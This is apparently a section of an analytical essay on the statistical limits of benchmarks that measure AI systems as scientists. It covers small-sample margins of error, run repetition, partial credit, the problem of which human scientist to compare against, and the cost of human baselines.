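ASI-Bench provides weaker evidence about each field because it has only 60 projects across 11 fields, an average of fewer than six per field. Suppose the scores of projects in one field have a standard deviation of 30 points. With five projects, the 95% margin of error for the field's average is 1.96 × 30 ÷ √5, or about 26 points. That is larger than the average drop in score when the method is removed from the instructions. The benchmark can support a conclusion about all 60 projects together, but not a claim that a system is autonomous in physics and dependent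 in medicine.

The minimum rule is especially unreliable with small samples. If a system's real ability is exactly 40% in all ten disciplines, and each discipline has 29 questions, chance alone will produce a lowest score of about 26% and a highest of about 54%, on average. A tester would see a serious weakness and an impressive strength that the system doesn't have. Adding more fields would make the lowest score fall further, so a broader test would make the system look less general.

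More questions would fix this. With about 370 in each discipline, the margin of error for a score of 40% would shrink to 5 points, and a system that was equally good in all ten disciplines would have a lowest score of about 36% on average. But that means about 3,700 questions for one type of task, almost three times as many as in all of SGI-Bench. Terminal-Bench kept fewer than one in thirteen proposed tasks, which suggests that good questions take a lot of work.

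Running each task several times is cheaper than adding tasks, but it can't replace them. On the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 79.2% in the Earth sciences, with a listed margin of 8.3 points. That matches one standard error for 24 independent runs, so a 95% margin would be about 16 points. But the 24 runs cover only eight tasks. If the agent always got the same result on a given task, the 24 runs would be no more informative than eight, and the 95% margin would be about 28 points.

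Partial credit makes a score from a small number of tasks more precise. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether agents can choose the next experiment, using 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. Each task is graded on 20 to 22 criteria, so an agent gets credit for a partly correct answer. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, with a 95% interval from 34% to 48%. The margin is about 7 percentage points, whereas 20 questions marked only right or wrong would give a margin of more than 20. The interval applies only to decisions like these 20, so it can't show how the agent would do in geology.

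### Which human scientist?

The Shanghai definition compares an AI with "a human scientist", but no human scientist is good at all ten of SGI-Bench's disciplines. Suppose a biologist scores 80% on the questions in her own field and 25% in each of the other nine. Her average is (80 + 9 × 25) ÷ 10, or 30.5%. A system that scored 35% in every field would beat her average, and that of a similar specialist in any other field, but score far below each specialist in their own field. Whether it had reached the level of a human scientist would depend on whether it was compared with one scientist across all ten fields or with a specialist in each.

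The standard is very high if the system has to match ten specialists, one in each field, and very low if it only has to match one typical researcher across all ten fields. A team seems a natural compromise, since teams do much of modern science, but the system would then be compared with a group unlike any single "human scientist".

Combining several AI models doesn't work as well as combining human specialists. A geologist and a neuroscientist have different gaps in their knowledge, so each can help the other. Song and colleagues found that top models from four companies tended to do well and badly at the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the correlations between their scores were all above 0.8. On 4 of the 22 questions about making a type of porous crystal, all four models gave the same wrong answer. A team of these models would have much the same weaknesses as any one of them.

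Few benchmarks have measured how well people perform. The leaderboards for SGI-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science list only AI systems. Liu and colleagues had 453 experts review the tasks in LifeSciBench, and nearly all agreed that the tasks were realistic, but the paper doesn't report how experts score on them.

LabBench compares agents' decisions with those a laboratory made. This is a real human standard, but the laboratory would get full marks by definition, even for a poor decision. A second group of biologists might have chosen a different experiment for good reasons. Testing such a group on the same 20 decisions would show how much of the missing 59% is due to bad judgment and how much to reasonable disagreement.

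Tests that compare AI with people give very different results. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* followed 27 models on eight biology tests over three years. OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. On EurekaBench, the best agent scored less than half as much as existing human research. The first comparison somewhat favors o3 because written questions suit a language model, and the second somewhat favors people because their research took far longer than the agents were allowed. SDE includes some tasks that people can hardly do without special tools, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal from its structure alone, so an unaided specialist's score would not be a useful standard for those tasks.

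Cost is a major reason for the missing scores. An expert's run on TasteVal cost $9,123. At that rate, having ten specialists in each of ten fields do one task each would cost more than $900,000. Short questions would be much cheaper, but they would be a weaker test of the ability to investigate.

It would make sense to test the two parts of the definition, proficiency and versatility, separately. Specialists set the standard for proficiency, so testers should compare the system with several specialists in each field, under the same time limit and with the same tools. Versatility in people is mostly the ability to learn. Francis Crick, for example, trained as a physicist and spent years learning biology before he and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA. A test of versatility would give the system and some good scientists from other fields the same unfamiliar problem and the same few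 weeks to learn what they need. The system would have an advantage in anything it had read about, so the problem should involve an instrument or dataset newer than its training.
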